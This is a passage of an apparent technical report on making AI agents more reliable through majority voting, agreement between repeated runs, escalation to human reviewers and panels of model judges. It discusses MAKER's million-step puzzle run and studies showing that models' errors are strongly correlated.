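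The guarantee held in all fifteen combinations of model and benchmark, but on harder tasks it relied heavily on the warning. With a target of 90%, GPT-4.1's lists for MMLU contained an acceptable answer or a justified warning 98% of the time, but an acceptable answer only 84% of the time. The warning appeared on 89% of the questions. Once the threshold reaches two entries, every unanimous case carries the warning, including those the model gets right. A company therefore can't use the warning to pick out the cases that need human review.

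Voting itself added little for GPT-4.1. Going from one sample to twenty reduced its error rate from 6.4% to 4.6% on GSM8K and from 21.2% to 20.0% on MMLU. On 15% of the MMLU questions, none of the twenty samples was right, so voting could not have helped. The gains from voting in 2022 are a poor guide to how much it will help a stronger model.

Despite the paper's title, the experiments used single-turn models, which receive one question and give one answer. The figures may not apply to an agent that looks up orders and makes payments. A company would need a test copy of its systems to use the method on such an agent, because ten runs on the live systems could pay the same refund ten times.

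### Agreement between runs of an agent

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) tested agreement between repeated answers from agents that take several steps. Four models searched for and read documents to answer 200 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from different documents. Each model attempted every question ten times, and Mehta used these runs to simulate two policies. One takes the majority answer of three runs, and the other accepts an answer only if all three runs agree.

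| Model | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, vote of three | Accuracy when all three agree | Share of questions where all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting improved accuracy by at most two points. Mehta attributes this to early wrong actions, which often commit the agent to a wrong path and lead to the same wrong answer on each run. Filtering worked much better for three of the models. Out of 1,000 questions, GPT-5 would have answered 552, with about 66 mistakes, and left 448 for people. A single run on all 1,000 would have produced about 204 mistakes. Three runs cost between 3 and 15 cents per question.

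Comparing Gemini 3 Pro's final answers hardly helped, but comparing its actions was informative. The model was right on 87% of the questions where its ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, and on 41% of those with four or more. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found a similar pattern in 1,140 runs of 19 tasks. Runs that used the same tools in the same order were more likely to succeed, while differences in the details passed to the tools were unrelated to success. A refund department should still compare those details, because they include the payment amount.

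### Sending doubtful cases to people

The made-up refund department from the first section can use agreement in the same way by running each of its 10,000 monthly claims twice, paying or refusing when the runs agree, and sending the rest to employees. On the 9,900 claims where the agent errs independently 1% of the time, the two runs disagree about 196 times (9,900 × 2 × 0.01 × 0.99). If the employees decide all of these correctly, the expected number of wrong decisions falls from 199 to 101. Employees review only about 2% of the claims, but all 100 systematic errors remain.

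In practice, employees also make mistakes. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, gives a formula for the effect of replacing doubtful answers, which applies equally well to human review. If a share *e* of the escalated decisions is wrong, and reviewers correct a share *r* of those but spoil a share *h* of the right ones, the net gain per escalated case is

$$er - (1-e)h.$$

Suppose 20% of the escalated decisions are wrong, and reviewers correct 90% of these and spoil 5% of the right ones. For every 100 escalated decisions, they correct 18 and spoil 4. If only 5% of the escalated decisions were wrong, the same reviewers would correct 4.5 and spoil 4.75, so review would slightly increase the number of errors.

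Having the agent try again is cheaper than asking a person, but may not improve the results. In one of Sethi's tests with a small model, a check based on agreement ranked right answers above wrong ones almost perfectly. But when the software replaced low-scoring answers with new attempts, every task had the same outcome as with a single attempt, and the process used more than four times as many model calls.

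### How much review two similar agents need

In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) present READY, a Scale AI framework for working out how much human review an agent needs. They tested 16 systems on 750 clinical audits, in which an agent reads a patient's record and answers a question such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. The agent also states its confidence, and the case goes to a clinician if that confidence is below a threshold. READY would also work with agreement between runs, but this study used only stated confidence.

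The reliability of agent and clinicians together is

$$R = c\,a + (1-c)\,b,$$

where *c* is the share of cases accepted without review, *a* is the accuracy on those cases and *b* is the clinicians' success rate on the others. No clinicians took part, and the researchers assumed that *b* was 90%. They chose each system's threshold on 375 cases, aiming 5 points above the 76% target, and then tested it on the other 375. A system qualified only if the lower confidence bound on its reliability was at least 76%.

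On the cases used to choose the thresholds, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time without review and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. To meet the same target, GPT-5.4 had to send 39.2% of cases to review and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%. Sonnet 5 was better at giving its wrong answers lower confidence. By the formula above, about 84% of its accepted answers were right, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4. If the two systems had picked cases for review at random, each would have had to send nearly half of them to meet the target.

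The percentages make the size of the gap look more certain than it is, because many of an agent's confidence scores are identical and the threshold can only move in jumps. Both systems ended up well above the target, with estimated reliabilities of 82.8% and 85.6%. These jumps can greatly change how many cases need review. For example, Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate, and Qwen's confidence was more informative, but Qwen needed review of 61.9% of cases and MiniMax only 33.9%. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values and could meet the target only by sending every case to a clinician.

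The results also depend on how accurate the reviewers are assumed to be. GPT-5.4 would still have qualified with clinicians who were right 80.5% of the time, and Sonnet 5 with clinicians who were right 67.7% of the time. Even under the original assumption, roughly one in six of the answers Sonnet 5 gave without review was wrong, which may be unacceptable in a hospital whatever the average.

The choice between stated confidence and agreement depends on the task. Mehta compared the two on 100 questions, using the score from the previous section, where 0.5 is no better than chance. Across three models, agreement scored between 0.65 and 0.74, and stated confidence scored between 0.48 and 0.55. Ding's comparison on 50 GPQA questions produced no clear winner. Stated confidence needs only one run, so a company with labelled cases can test it first and pay for repeated runs only if those runs identify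 more of the errors than stated confidence does.

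## Completing a million-step task by voting on every step

Mehta's tests showed that voting on an agent's final answer helps little once an early mistake has thrown off the whole run. Voting on each step can correct the mistake before the next step builds on it. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that used this method to complete a puzzle of 1,048,575 steps without an error. Most of the researchers work at the AI laboratory of Cognizant, an IT services company.

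### How errors add up over a long task

If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it gets all *n* steps right with probability $p^n$. When *p* is 99%, this probability is 96% for the four steps of the kettle claim, 37% for 100 steps and 0.004% for 1,000 steps.

*GraphFlow* (2026) reports a clinical pilot of an automated workflow system in which 97.08% of attempts to create an order in the health-record system succeeded. If failures were independent, a process with ten such orders would finish without a failure 74% of the time. Failures often aren't independent, because one outage can stop many orders at once, while retries and staff recover others.

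Arbuzov and colleagues argue that the formula is too pessimistic for language models, because most of what a model writes is easy and the risk lies in a few key decisions. If only five of 100 steps carried a 1% risk and the rest carried none, the chance of success would be 95%. Their argument combines findings from separate studies, and nobody has measured all its quantities on one benchmark. If the argument holds for business processes, a company could vote only on the few risky decisions, provided the agent's errors there are random.

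### One model call for each move

The puzzle is the Towers of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks, the puzzle takes at least $2^D - 1$ moves, so 20 disks take just over a million. Researchers at Apple had found earlier in 2025 that leading reasoning models solved small versions but failed completely beyond about eight disks, or 255 moves.

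MAKER makes a separate model call for every move. Each call contains the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, but no earlier history, which could distract the model. The strategy determines every move. If the last move did not involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise, it should make the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disk. The model returns its move and the resulting position, which ordinary software copies into the next call.

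This design is vulnerable to errors because a wrong position goes straight into the next call, and no later call contains the information needed to detect it. MAKER therefore has to get every step right the first time.

### The race between two answers

For each step, the software draws answers, counting each as a vote, until one answer has *k* more votes than any other. Suppose each vote goes to the right answer with probability *p* and to a single wrong answer with probability $1-p$. This is the worst case, since the right answer wins more easily when the wrong votes are split among several answers.

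If the right answer wins after *w* wrong votes, it must have received $w+k$ votes, and that exact sequence of votes has probability $p^{w+k}(1-p)^w$. Swapping every right vote for a wrong one, and the reverse, gives a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability $p^w(1-p)^{w+k}$. The winning sequence is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely as its mirror image, whatever *w* is. Every possible race has such a mirror image, so the same ratio holds for the overall chances of winning and losing. These add up to 1, which gives

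$$P(\text{right answer wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}.$$

The stopping rule is a form of Wald's sequential test, used in an earlier section for pass-or-fail verdicts. After each vote, the test divides the probability of the votes so far if one answer is right by their probability if the other is right. Here that ratio depends only on the lead, so a score of 10 to 7 is as convincing as 3 to 0. Stopping at a fixed lead therefore means stopping at a fixed strength of evidence, and no other rule with the same error rate needs fewer votes on average.

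For a model that is right 99% of the time on every step, the formula gives the following results over the whole puzzle:

| Lead required (*k*) | Chance that a step goes wrong | Expected wrong steps | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | practically 0 |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | practically 0 |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.1 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

### The million-step run

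Meyerson and colleagues first tested several models on a random sample of steps. Small models without extended reasoning made about as few errors as reasoning models, and the error rate did not rise with the number of disks. The team chose OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, which they expected to cost thousands of dollars less than the other proprietary models. The open model gpt-oss-20B looked even cheaper, but the service hosting it was less reliable.

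At the measured error rate, a 95% chance of a perfect run required a lead of three votes. By the formula above, the rate was therefore between 0.02% and 0.36% per step. At 0.1%, roughly the rate the team saw among shorter responses in the full run, a lead of three gives a 99.9% chance of no error. The run needed at least three votes on each step, or more than 3.1 million model calls.

MAKER also discards any response that is longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and asks again. The researchers did not repair badly formatted answers, as many developers would, because they suspected that such answers often follow confused reasoning. The error rate rose to around 10% for responses longer than about 700 tokens. In one long response, the model overlooked that disk 2 was underneath disk 1. It found three apparently legal moves when, according to the strategy, there should have been only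 one, and it repeated the same arguments until it reached the length limit.

Such responses were so rare that discarding them barely changed the average error rate, but it did reduce the number of steps where the first two votes were both wrong. If errors were independent, there should have been no more than one or two of these steps in the entire run. The researchers counted many more when they accepted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, and fewer when they discarded both.

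Step 10,241 took 18 votes, more than any other. The paper prints two of the wrong answers. In both, the model read one peg's list of disks from the wrong end and moved disk 13 onto a peg whose top disk was number 2. The two answers described the resulting position differently, so the software counted them as separate candidates. If it had compared only the moves, it would have combined their votes into one stronger candidate against the right answer.

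Both answers also put a larger disk on a smaller one, which the rules forbid. The format check confirmed that all 20 disks appeared exactly once, but it did not test for this. A few lines of code would have rejected both answers without voting. A company with firm rules about amounts or dates should likewise apply them before it counts votes.

### Why small steps keep the cost down

A step takes about $k/(2p-1)$ votes on average, which is 4.1 for *p* = 0.99 and *k* = 4. At that accuracy, raising the required lead by one vote makes a wrong result about 99 times rarer, so a task can be about 99 times as long with the same overall reliability. For a 90% chance of no error, a thousand steps need a lead of two, a million need four and a billion need five. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps *s*, so the total number of votes grows in proportion to $s \ln s$.

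The cost rises much faster if each call has to produce several moves. Two responses then count as the same vote only if they match on every move, and a response of *m* moves is entirely right with probability $p^m$. Most long responses contain an error, usually a different one each time, so many of the votes paid for match no others. In the paper's model, this multiplies the cost per move by $1/p^{m-1}$. With *p* = 0.99, the factor is 1.1 for ten moves per call, 2.7 for 100 and about 23,000 for 1,000. For the whole puzzle in one call, the factor has more than 4,500 digits.

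Most business processes have far fewer than a million steps. For the four steps of a refund claim, the factor is 1.03, so splitting the claim barely reduces the number of votes needed. Splitting is still useful because software can then compare the order number and purchase date with the records before the agent decides anything.

### Steps the model usually gets wrong

As with a simple majority vote, extra votes make the result worse on steps where the model usually gives the same wrong answer. If *p* is 0.4 on some step, the right answer wins 23% of the time when the required lead is three votes, and 1.7% of the time when it is ten. One such step can ruin a long task even if the model is reliable on all the others.

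*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found such steps in another puzzle. In Checkers Jumping, a player swaps two rows of *n* pieces by sliding and jumping, which takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves. As in MAKER, the model received the strategy, made one move per call and voted until an answer led by three, but the researchers did not discard suspicious answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle in every run with 14 pieces a side, in none with 15 and in 96% with 16. The model almost never erred on most steps, but with 15 pieces it was wrong more than half the time on a few of them. Length can't explain the difference, since the version with 16 pieces takes 33 more moves than the one with 15.

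In the Towers of Hanoi, by contrast, o4-mini's error rate stayed at or below 8% on every step for puzzles of up to 12 disks. MAKER's success was therefore largely due to the choice of puzzle. If risk is concentrated in a few decisions, as Arbuzov and colleagues suggest, longer tasks become more feasible, but voting won't correct those decisions if the model consistently gets them wrong.

Pushkin and Abbé had some success giving the model more context. When the first answers to a step disagree, their system asks the model to work out the next eight moves, starting from both the current position and the previous one, and votes on the results. With 13 pieces a side, this raised o4-mini's success rate from zero to 76%. Voting on the smallest possible steps takes little compute, but those steps can leave out information that the model needs to notice a mistake. The extra work begins only after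 a disagreement, so the system still accepts a wrong answer that comes up every time.

### What a business process would need

Voting on every step works only if somebody knows the steps in advance, software can tell whether two answers are the same, and at every step the right answer is more likely than any wrong one.

Meyerson and colleagues assume the steps are given. Kar and Kumar (2025), in *Curriculum Guided Massive Multi Agent System Solving For Robust Long Horizon Tasks*, call this unrealistic for real workflows, whose steps are irregular and often have to be worked out along the way. The criticism is fair for a complicated contract dispute but less so for refunds, where the company has usually written down the procedure. Kar and Kumar tested their alternative on the Towers of Hanoi too, so their results don't settle the question. In a preliminary experiment, Meyerson's team had agents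 split up multiplication problems themselves and vote on how to do it. With enough votes, the agents solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. Unlike a plan for settling a dispute, though, a multiplication problem has one exact answer.

Comparing answers is easy for an order number or an amount and hard for a letter to a customer. The votes also have to be on proposed actions, so that the software carries out the chosen action only once.

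In the made-up refund department, the last condition fails for the 100 claims a month that the agent always gets wrong, and requiring a larger lead would not correct them. On the other claims, drawing decisions until one led by two votes would cut the expected errors from 99 to about one, without human review.

Meyerson and colleagues agree with the common objection that a short program solves the Towers of Hanoi perfectly. They say they wanted to test whether a model can carry out a very long series of steps, and the puzzle is convenient for this because the right answer to each step is known. In response to the objection that real tasks tolerate a few errors, they say that some safety-critical systems don't, and that aiming for zero errors reveals rare ones that researchers would otherwise overlook.

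These are good reasons for a research experiment. A company has less reason to copy it, because ordinary code is better for any step whose rules are as complete as the puzzle's. The steps that need a model, such as deciding whether a customer's story counts as a manufacturing fault, are the ones where the right answer is least certain to get the most votes.

### Tests closer to business work

Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the laboratory's own account of MAKER, names hospitals, factories and government as possible users but reports no results from any of them. The most direct attempt to apply the idea to office work comes from Lyzr, a company that sells agent software. In *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Patel, Surendira and colleagues split invoice checks, support tickets and contract reviews into small steps. Three inexpensive models produced five answers to each step, and the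 system asked for up to 13 if there was no clear majority. It grouped answers by similarity of meaning, which could put two different amounts in the same group, so it is safer to compare amounts as numbers.

In one example, the system checked a $47,832.15 invoice in eight steps and found a $234.18 overcharge. At the step that combined the discrepancies, four of five answers agreed. The fifth had added a column incorrectly, an error that doing the sum in a spreadsheet would have avoided.

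The paper's headline result is 3.4 errors per million steps, a well-known quality standard in manufacturing. Its appendix states that the error figures follow directly from the binomial formula, so they were calculated, not observed. For 13 independent answers that are each wrong 5% of the time, the formula gives about 1.0 wrong majorities per million steps, not 3.4. The calculation also assumes 13 answers for every step, but the system collected more than five on only about 11% of steps. Patel and colleagues report a correlation of 0.08 between the errors of different models, and with that correlation their own formula for correlated errors gives about 4,000 errors per million. To demonstrate a rate of 3.4 by testing, they would have had to check about 880,000 steps without finding an error.

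Results on workflow planning are less encouraging. *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026) examines 265 cases in which a vote between complete workflows chose a wrong one. Only 27.5% of the winners used the right tools in the right order, and none passed all the right details to those tools. Wrong workflows that won by a large margin were more likely to have the right tools than those that won narrowly (36.4% against 18.8%). A reviewer who checked only the sequence of tools would therefore be more likely to miss the mistakes that won by a large margin. In a refund workflow, the wrong detail could be the amount or the account number.

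Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, tested a long calculation in which, as in bookkeeping, a single miscopied number makes everything after it wrong. A model computed MD5, a standard fingerprint of a piece of text, through 196 dependent tool calls. In the most demanding version, one copy of the model carried four numbers from call to call while other copies did the arithmetic, with a vote of three on each operation. The votes removed almost all of the arithmetic errors. Most failed runs went wrong because the copy carrying the numbers, whose work was not checked by a vote, put a number in the wrong place or skipped a step.

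Some of these failures followed a pattern. Seven long runs skipped exactly rounds 40 to 47 of the 64, and none of the successful runs did. Even when the researchers corrected every arithmetic result, runs with such mistakes still failed. MAKER avoids part of this problem because its votes cover the new position as well as the move, and ordinary software decides which step comes next. A company that wants an agent to help close its monthly accounts can similarly keep the running balances and the list of remaining steps in a database and ask the model only for the entries that need judgment.

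## Forty-eight programs and nine judges: do independent copies fail independently?

The made-up refund department expects 199 wrong decisions a month: 99 random errors among 9,900 claims, and 100 systematic ones. Suppose it runs every claim three times and takes the majority decision. At an error rate of 1% per run, one of the 9,900 then goes wrong only if at least two of its three runs do, which has a probability of

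$$3 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.99 + 0.01^3 = 0.000298.$$

The expected number of random errors falls from 99 to about 3, but all 100 systematic errors remain. The total drops from 199 to about 103 at three times the cost, and further runs could remove only the remaining 3 or so random errors.

An obvious remedy is to give the votes to different models, or to programs by different authors, in the hope that they won't all misread the rule about orders in two parcels. This works only if they don't make mistakes on the same items much more often than they would if their errors were independent. Software engineers tested that assumption on human programmers long before AI models could write code.

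### Twenty-seven programs by students

In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several people or teams write a program from the same specification without consulting each other. All the versions process each input, and the system uses the output that most of them produce. If three versions each failed independently on one input in 1,000, two or more would fail together on about three inputs in a million.

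*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the best-known test of this idea. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a version of the same missile-defence program, which reads radar data, checks 15 geometric conditions and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran all 27 on one million random inputs. They counted a failure whenever any of a version's 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

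Six of the programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently, the expected number would have been 127, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a blog post on the experiment and its successors.

Students at both universities had made the same mistakes. For example, four of the programs compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but they can give different results once the computer rounds the numbers.

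### The same test with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used five coding tools with a total of 23 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and asked each model to write one version each in Pascal, Python and Rust from the original specification. Of the resulting 69 configurations, twelve produced no program, five produced programs that crashed and four produced programs that gave a wrong answer in the 200 entry tests, leaving 48 programs.

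The test for independence starts from each program's own failure rate, $p_i$. If failures are independent, the probability that two or more programs fail on the same input is

$$P = 1 - \prod_i (1-p_i) - \sum_i p_i \prod_{j \neq i} (1-p_j),$$

which is 1 minus the probability that none fails and the probability that exactly one does. For the 48 programs, this gives 115.36 inputs in a million. The researchers observed 429, which is 29 standard deviations too many.

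| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per million inputs | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed: expected | 127 | 115 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed: observed | 1,255 | 429 |

The agents' programs failed less often than the students', although Shape of Code notes that later experiments with human programmers also had much lower error rates than the one in 1986. The lower number of shared failures is less reassuring than it looks. The totals that Ron and colleagues report fit the following breakdown exactly:

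| Programs | Inputs on which they failed |
|---|---|
| 27 | None |
| 18 | The same 419 inputs (two of the programs also failed on others) |
| 2 | The same 10 inputs |
| 1 | 434 inputs on which no other program failed |

If this breakdown is right, more than a third of the programs failed together on each of the 419 inputs. In 1986, at most eight of the 27 programs failed together, and on only two inputs. The agents made fewer mistakes than the students, but the agents' mistakes were more alike. The group of 18 includes programs in all three languages and from several companies' tools.

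### A hard rule and an ambiguous one

Most of the shared failures came from two of the 15 conditions. Both test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, so the program has to find the smallest circle that contains them. Many of the agents' programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points. When the points lie almost in a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains them, so the program wrongly reports that they don't fit.

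The paper attributes most of the errors to parts of the specification that are hard or ambiguous. This fault came from a hard part, since the condition has only one reasonable meaning. Ambiguity caused a smaller group of failures, because the specification allows two ways of measuring an angle, and rounding can make their results differ in borderline cases. Knight and Leveson likewise concluded that the shared faults they had examined were not due to flaws in the specification, which they had already corrected after an earlier experiment.

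In a refund department, clearer wording can resolve an ambiguous policy, but it won't help if the policy is already clear and the agents still misread it. In that case, the department needs test cases for the policy.

### What voting achieved

Ron and colleagues then formed all 17,296 possible groups of three from the 48 programs and took a majority vote in each. The average number of failures fell from 387.44 for single programs to 130.99 for the voting groups, and 11,844 groups never failed. They call this the strongest evidence to date that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

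However, 27 of the 48 programs never failed on their own. A program picked at random had a 56% chance of being flawless, and a random group of three had a 68% chance. Any group with at least two flawless programs is flawless whatever the third does, which accounts for 10,296 of the 11,844 flawless groups. Voting produced a perfect record despite two or three faulty programs in only 1,548 groups.

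One very bad program strongly affects the averages. It failed on 10,469 inputs, accounting for more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average would be 173 for single programs and, by the breakdown above, 123 for voting groups, so voting would have removed 29% of the failures instead of 66%.

Voting still protects well against an unusually bad program that nobody has identified. No group failed on more than 419 inputs, even when it included the worst program. But voting doesn't protect against the shared fault if two of the three programs in a group have it.

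The entry test was too short to find that fault. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests. A 95% chance of catching it would require about 7,150 tests. A company can run that many only if it has a reliable source of correct answers, such as past claims that experienced employees have decided.

Another option is to stop whenever the versions disagree, as the refund department did with pairs of runs. Knight and Leveson mention that the Airbus A310 had two programs for its slats and flaps, and that the system disconnected if their results differed by too much. Under this rule, a failure shared by the agents' programs could go unnoticed only if all three programs in a group came from the 18 with the same fault. That is true of 816 groups, or 5%, whereas majority voting failed at least once in 32% of groups.

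### Nine judges

Companies also use AI models to judge other models' work, and some use a panel of judges from different developers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it disagreed with the most common human answer.

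Kohli measures how much the judges' errors overlap by recording each judge's errors as a list of ones and zeros and calculating the correlation between every two lists. A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and 1 means both judges err on exactly the same items. The average correlation over all pairs, *r*, is 0.391.

The next step converts this correlation into an effective number of votes. Suppose that *k* judges all have the same variance $\sigma^2$ in their errors and the same correlation *r* with each other. The variance of their average error is then

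$$\frac{\sigma^2}{k}\,\bigl(1 + (k-1)r\bigr).$$

For *n* independent judges it would be $\sigma^2/n$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges whose average would vary just as much:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

For the nine judges, that is

$$\frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = \frac{9}{4.128} = 2.18.$$

At the same correlation, five judges are equivalent to 1.95 independent votes, and adding more judges could never raise that number above 1/0.391, or 2.56. The formula comes from survey statistics, where pollsters use it to calculate how much less they learn from several people in one household than from the same number of strangers.

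The refund department's repeated runs have a similar problem. About half of the errors in each run are systematic, so the correlation between two runs is about 0.50. Three runs of every claim are therefore worth 1.5 independent votes, and no number of runs is worth much more than 2. Total agreement on a small group of wrong decisions is enough to produce a correlation this high, even if the runs differ on other claims.

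### The panel against its best member

Kohli repeated the test on three other sets of 1,000 items. SNLI has the same three possible answers as MNLI, the set used in the main test. In AlphaNLI, the judge picks the more plausible of two explanations, and in RewardBench, the better of two replies to a user. The last column shows the simulated accuracy of a majority vote if judges with the same error rates voted independently.

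| Items | Panel of nine | Best single judge | Nine independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The panel was never clearly better than its best member and was worse on three of the four sets. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes barely helped. For instance, weighting each judge by its accuracy raised the result on MNLI from 72.0% to 72.2%.

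This comparison is a little unfair to the panel, because Kohli needed the correct answers to know which judge was best. The average judge was right on 67.5% of the MNLI items, so a company that doesn't know which judge is best would gain about 4.5 percentage points from using all nine. With a few hundred labelled cases of its own, the company could look for the best judge and save the cost of the other eight.

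All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 of the MNLI items, and 90.9% of those answers were right. On the other 681 items, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. Unanimous answers were therefore more reliable, but their 9% error rate is far above the roughly 0.02% that Kohli calculates for independent judges.

Some of these errors may not be real errors. Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed, and if 55 of 100 people choose one answer and 45 another, a judge that sides with the 45 isn't plainly wrong. On the 179 items where at least 80 people agreed, the nine judges were worth 2.67 votes, which is better but still far below nine. On RewardBench, which has definite right answers, the panel was worth only 1.99 votes.

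Rewording the question, reordering the possible answers and raising the temperature made almost no difference. Having the judges reason step by step made their errors more alike, lowering the effective number of votes to 1.94.

### Larger and newer panels

Newer models behave much like the judges in Kohli's panel. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) reports a test of 32 judges from ten companies, including GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on the same three kinds of sentence task. By the same formula, the 32 judges were together worth between 1.97 and 2.23 votes, no more than Kohli's nine.

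The figure also varies with the task. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models made trading calls on shares, and their errors had a correlation of 0.96, so the three were worth 1.03 independent votes. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with 64.9% if their errors had been independent. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a panel of 21 combinations of model and instructions that labelled products for online shops. The panel was worth about 2.6 independent votes, yet it was more accurate than any of its members. A panel with few effective votes can therefore still be useful, and a company has to compare it directly with its best member to find out.

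### Models from different companies

Using models from several companies helps less than one might expect. In Kohli's panel, the average correlation was about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for two from different companies. The three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the most similar at 0.60. The difference was larger in the product-labelling panel, where the average was 0.53 for models from the same company and 0.34 for models from different companies.

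Kim, Garg and colleagues studied more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time. Random choices would have matched 33% of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but only by 2 to 7 percentage points on the two question sets. More accurate models also shared more of their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

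The pattern also appears in legal work. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them, but a correct answer loses the vote when more models choose the same wrong one.

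The questions were part of the cause. Some of the hardest ones referred to a document the models had not received or to a court ruling issued after their training. A refund agent that can't see the second parcel's delivery date has the same problem, and so does every other agent that reads the same file.

### Choosing models that differ

The evidence so far is against assuming independence, but dissimilar models do share fewer errors than similar ones. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, measured the difference on 224 programming problems with twelve models. They calculated how much a vote would improve reliability if the programs failed independently, and then what share of that improvement it actually delivered:

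| Programs in the vote | Three programs | Five programs |
|---|---|---|
| All from the same model | 27% | 24% |
| From at least two models | 44% | 44% |

Mixing models made voting considerably more effective, but voting still delivered less than half the benefit it would have if the programs failed independently. The most complementary pair of models reached 59% of that benefit with three programs and 69% with five. Changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the instructions hardly helped at all. But no combination was more reliable than the best single model, GPT-OSS, whose programs were right 98% of the time.

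The programs' failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest value allowed, than on ordinary ones. In a business rule, the last day of a return period is such an input. The researchers also read about 650 faulty programs and found that different failures often had the same cause. For one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, most of which came from one misunderstanding of the task. Counting shared failures can therefore make programs look more independent than they are.

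Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures, whereas Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar ones. But the first study counted failures on the same tests, while the second counted identical wrong answers. A company choosing models can't rely on either pattern, so it has to check the models' errors on its own work.

That check requires cases with known answers. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, propose a way to choose models without such cases. They collected replies from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and used a file-compression program to measure how similar the replies were. Two texts that share a lot of structure take up less space when compressed together than when compressed separately. The researchers corrected for the length of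 the replies and their mix of characters.

They then picked the 200 most varied of all 501,942 possible groups of five models and compared them with groups of equally accurate models. On ten sets of test questions, the varied groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions under majority vote, and the comparison groups gave 12.7. The difference before rounding is 1.26, with a 95% interval from 0.35 to 2.17. The varied groups also gave slightly more correct answers, 72.4 per 100 compared with 71.6. On the remaining questions, no three models agreed.

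So careful selection removed about one wrong answer in ten. If the refund department cut the 103 errors that remain after a three-run vote by the same proportion, it would still have about 93. The real effect could be larger or smaller, because it depends on whether most of the chosen models read the two-parcel rule correctly. Requiring four of the five models to agree didn't add to the benefit. The varied groups then left more questions unanswered, and the answers they gave were no more accurate.

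Li and colleagues got a similarly modest result when they used known answers to choose judges. They started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced up to two of them with less accurate judges whose errors were less similar. Accuracy rose by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. They measured this on the same items they used to choose the replacements, so the gain on new items may be smaller.

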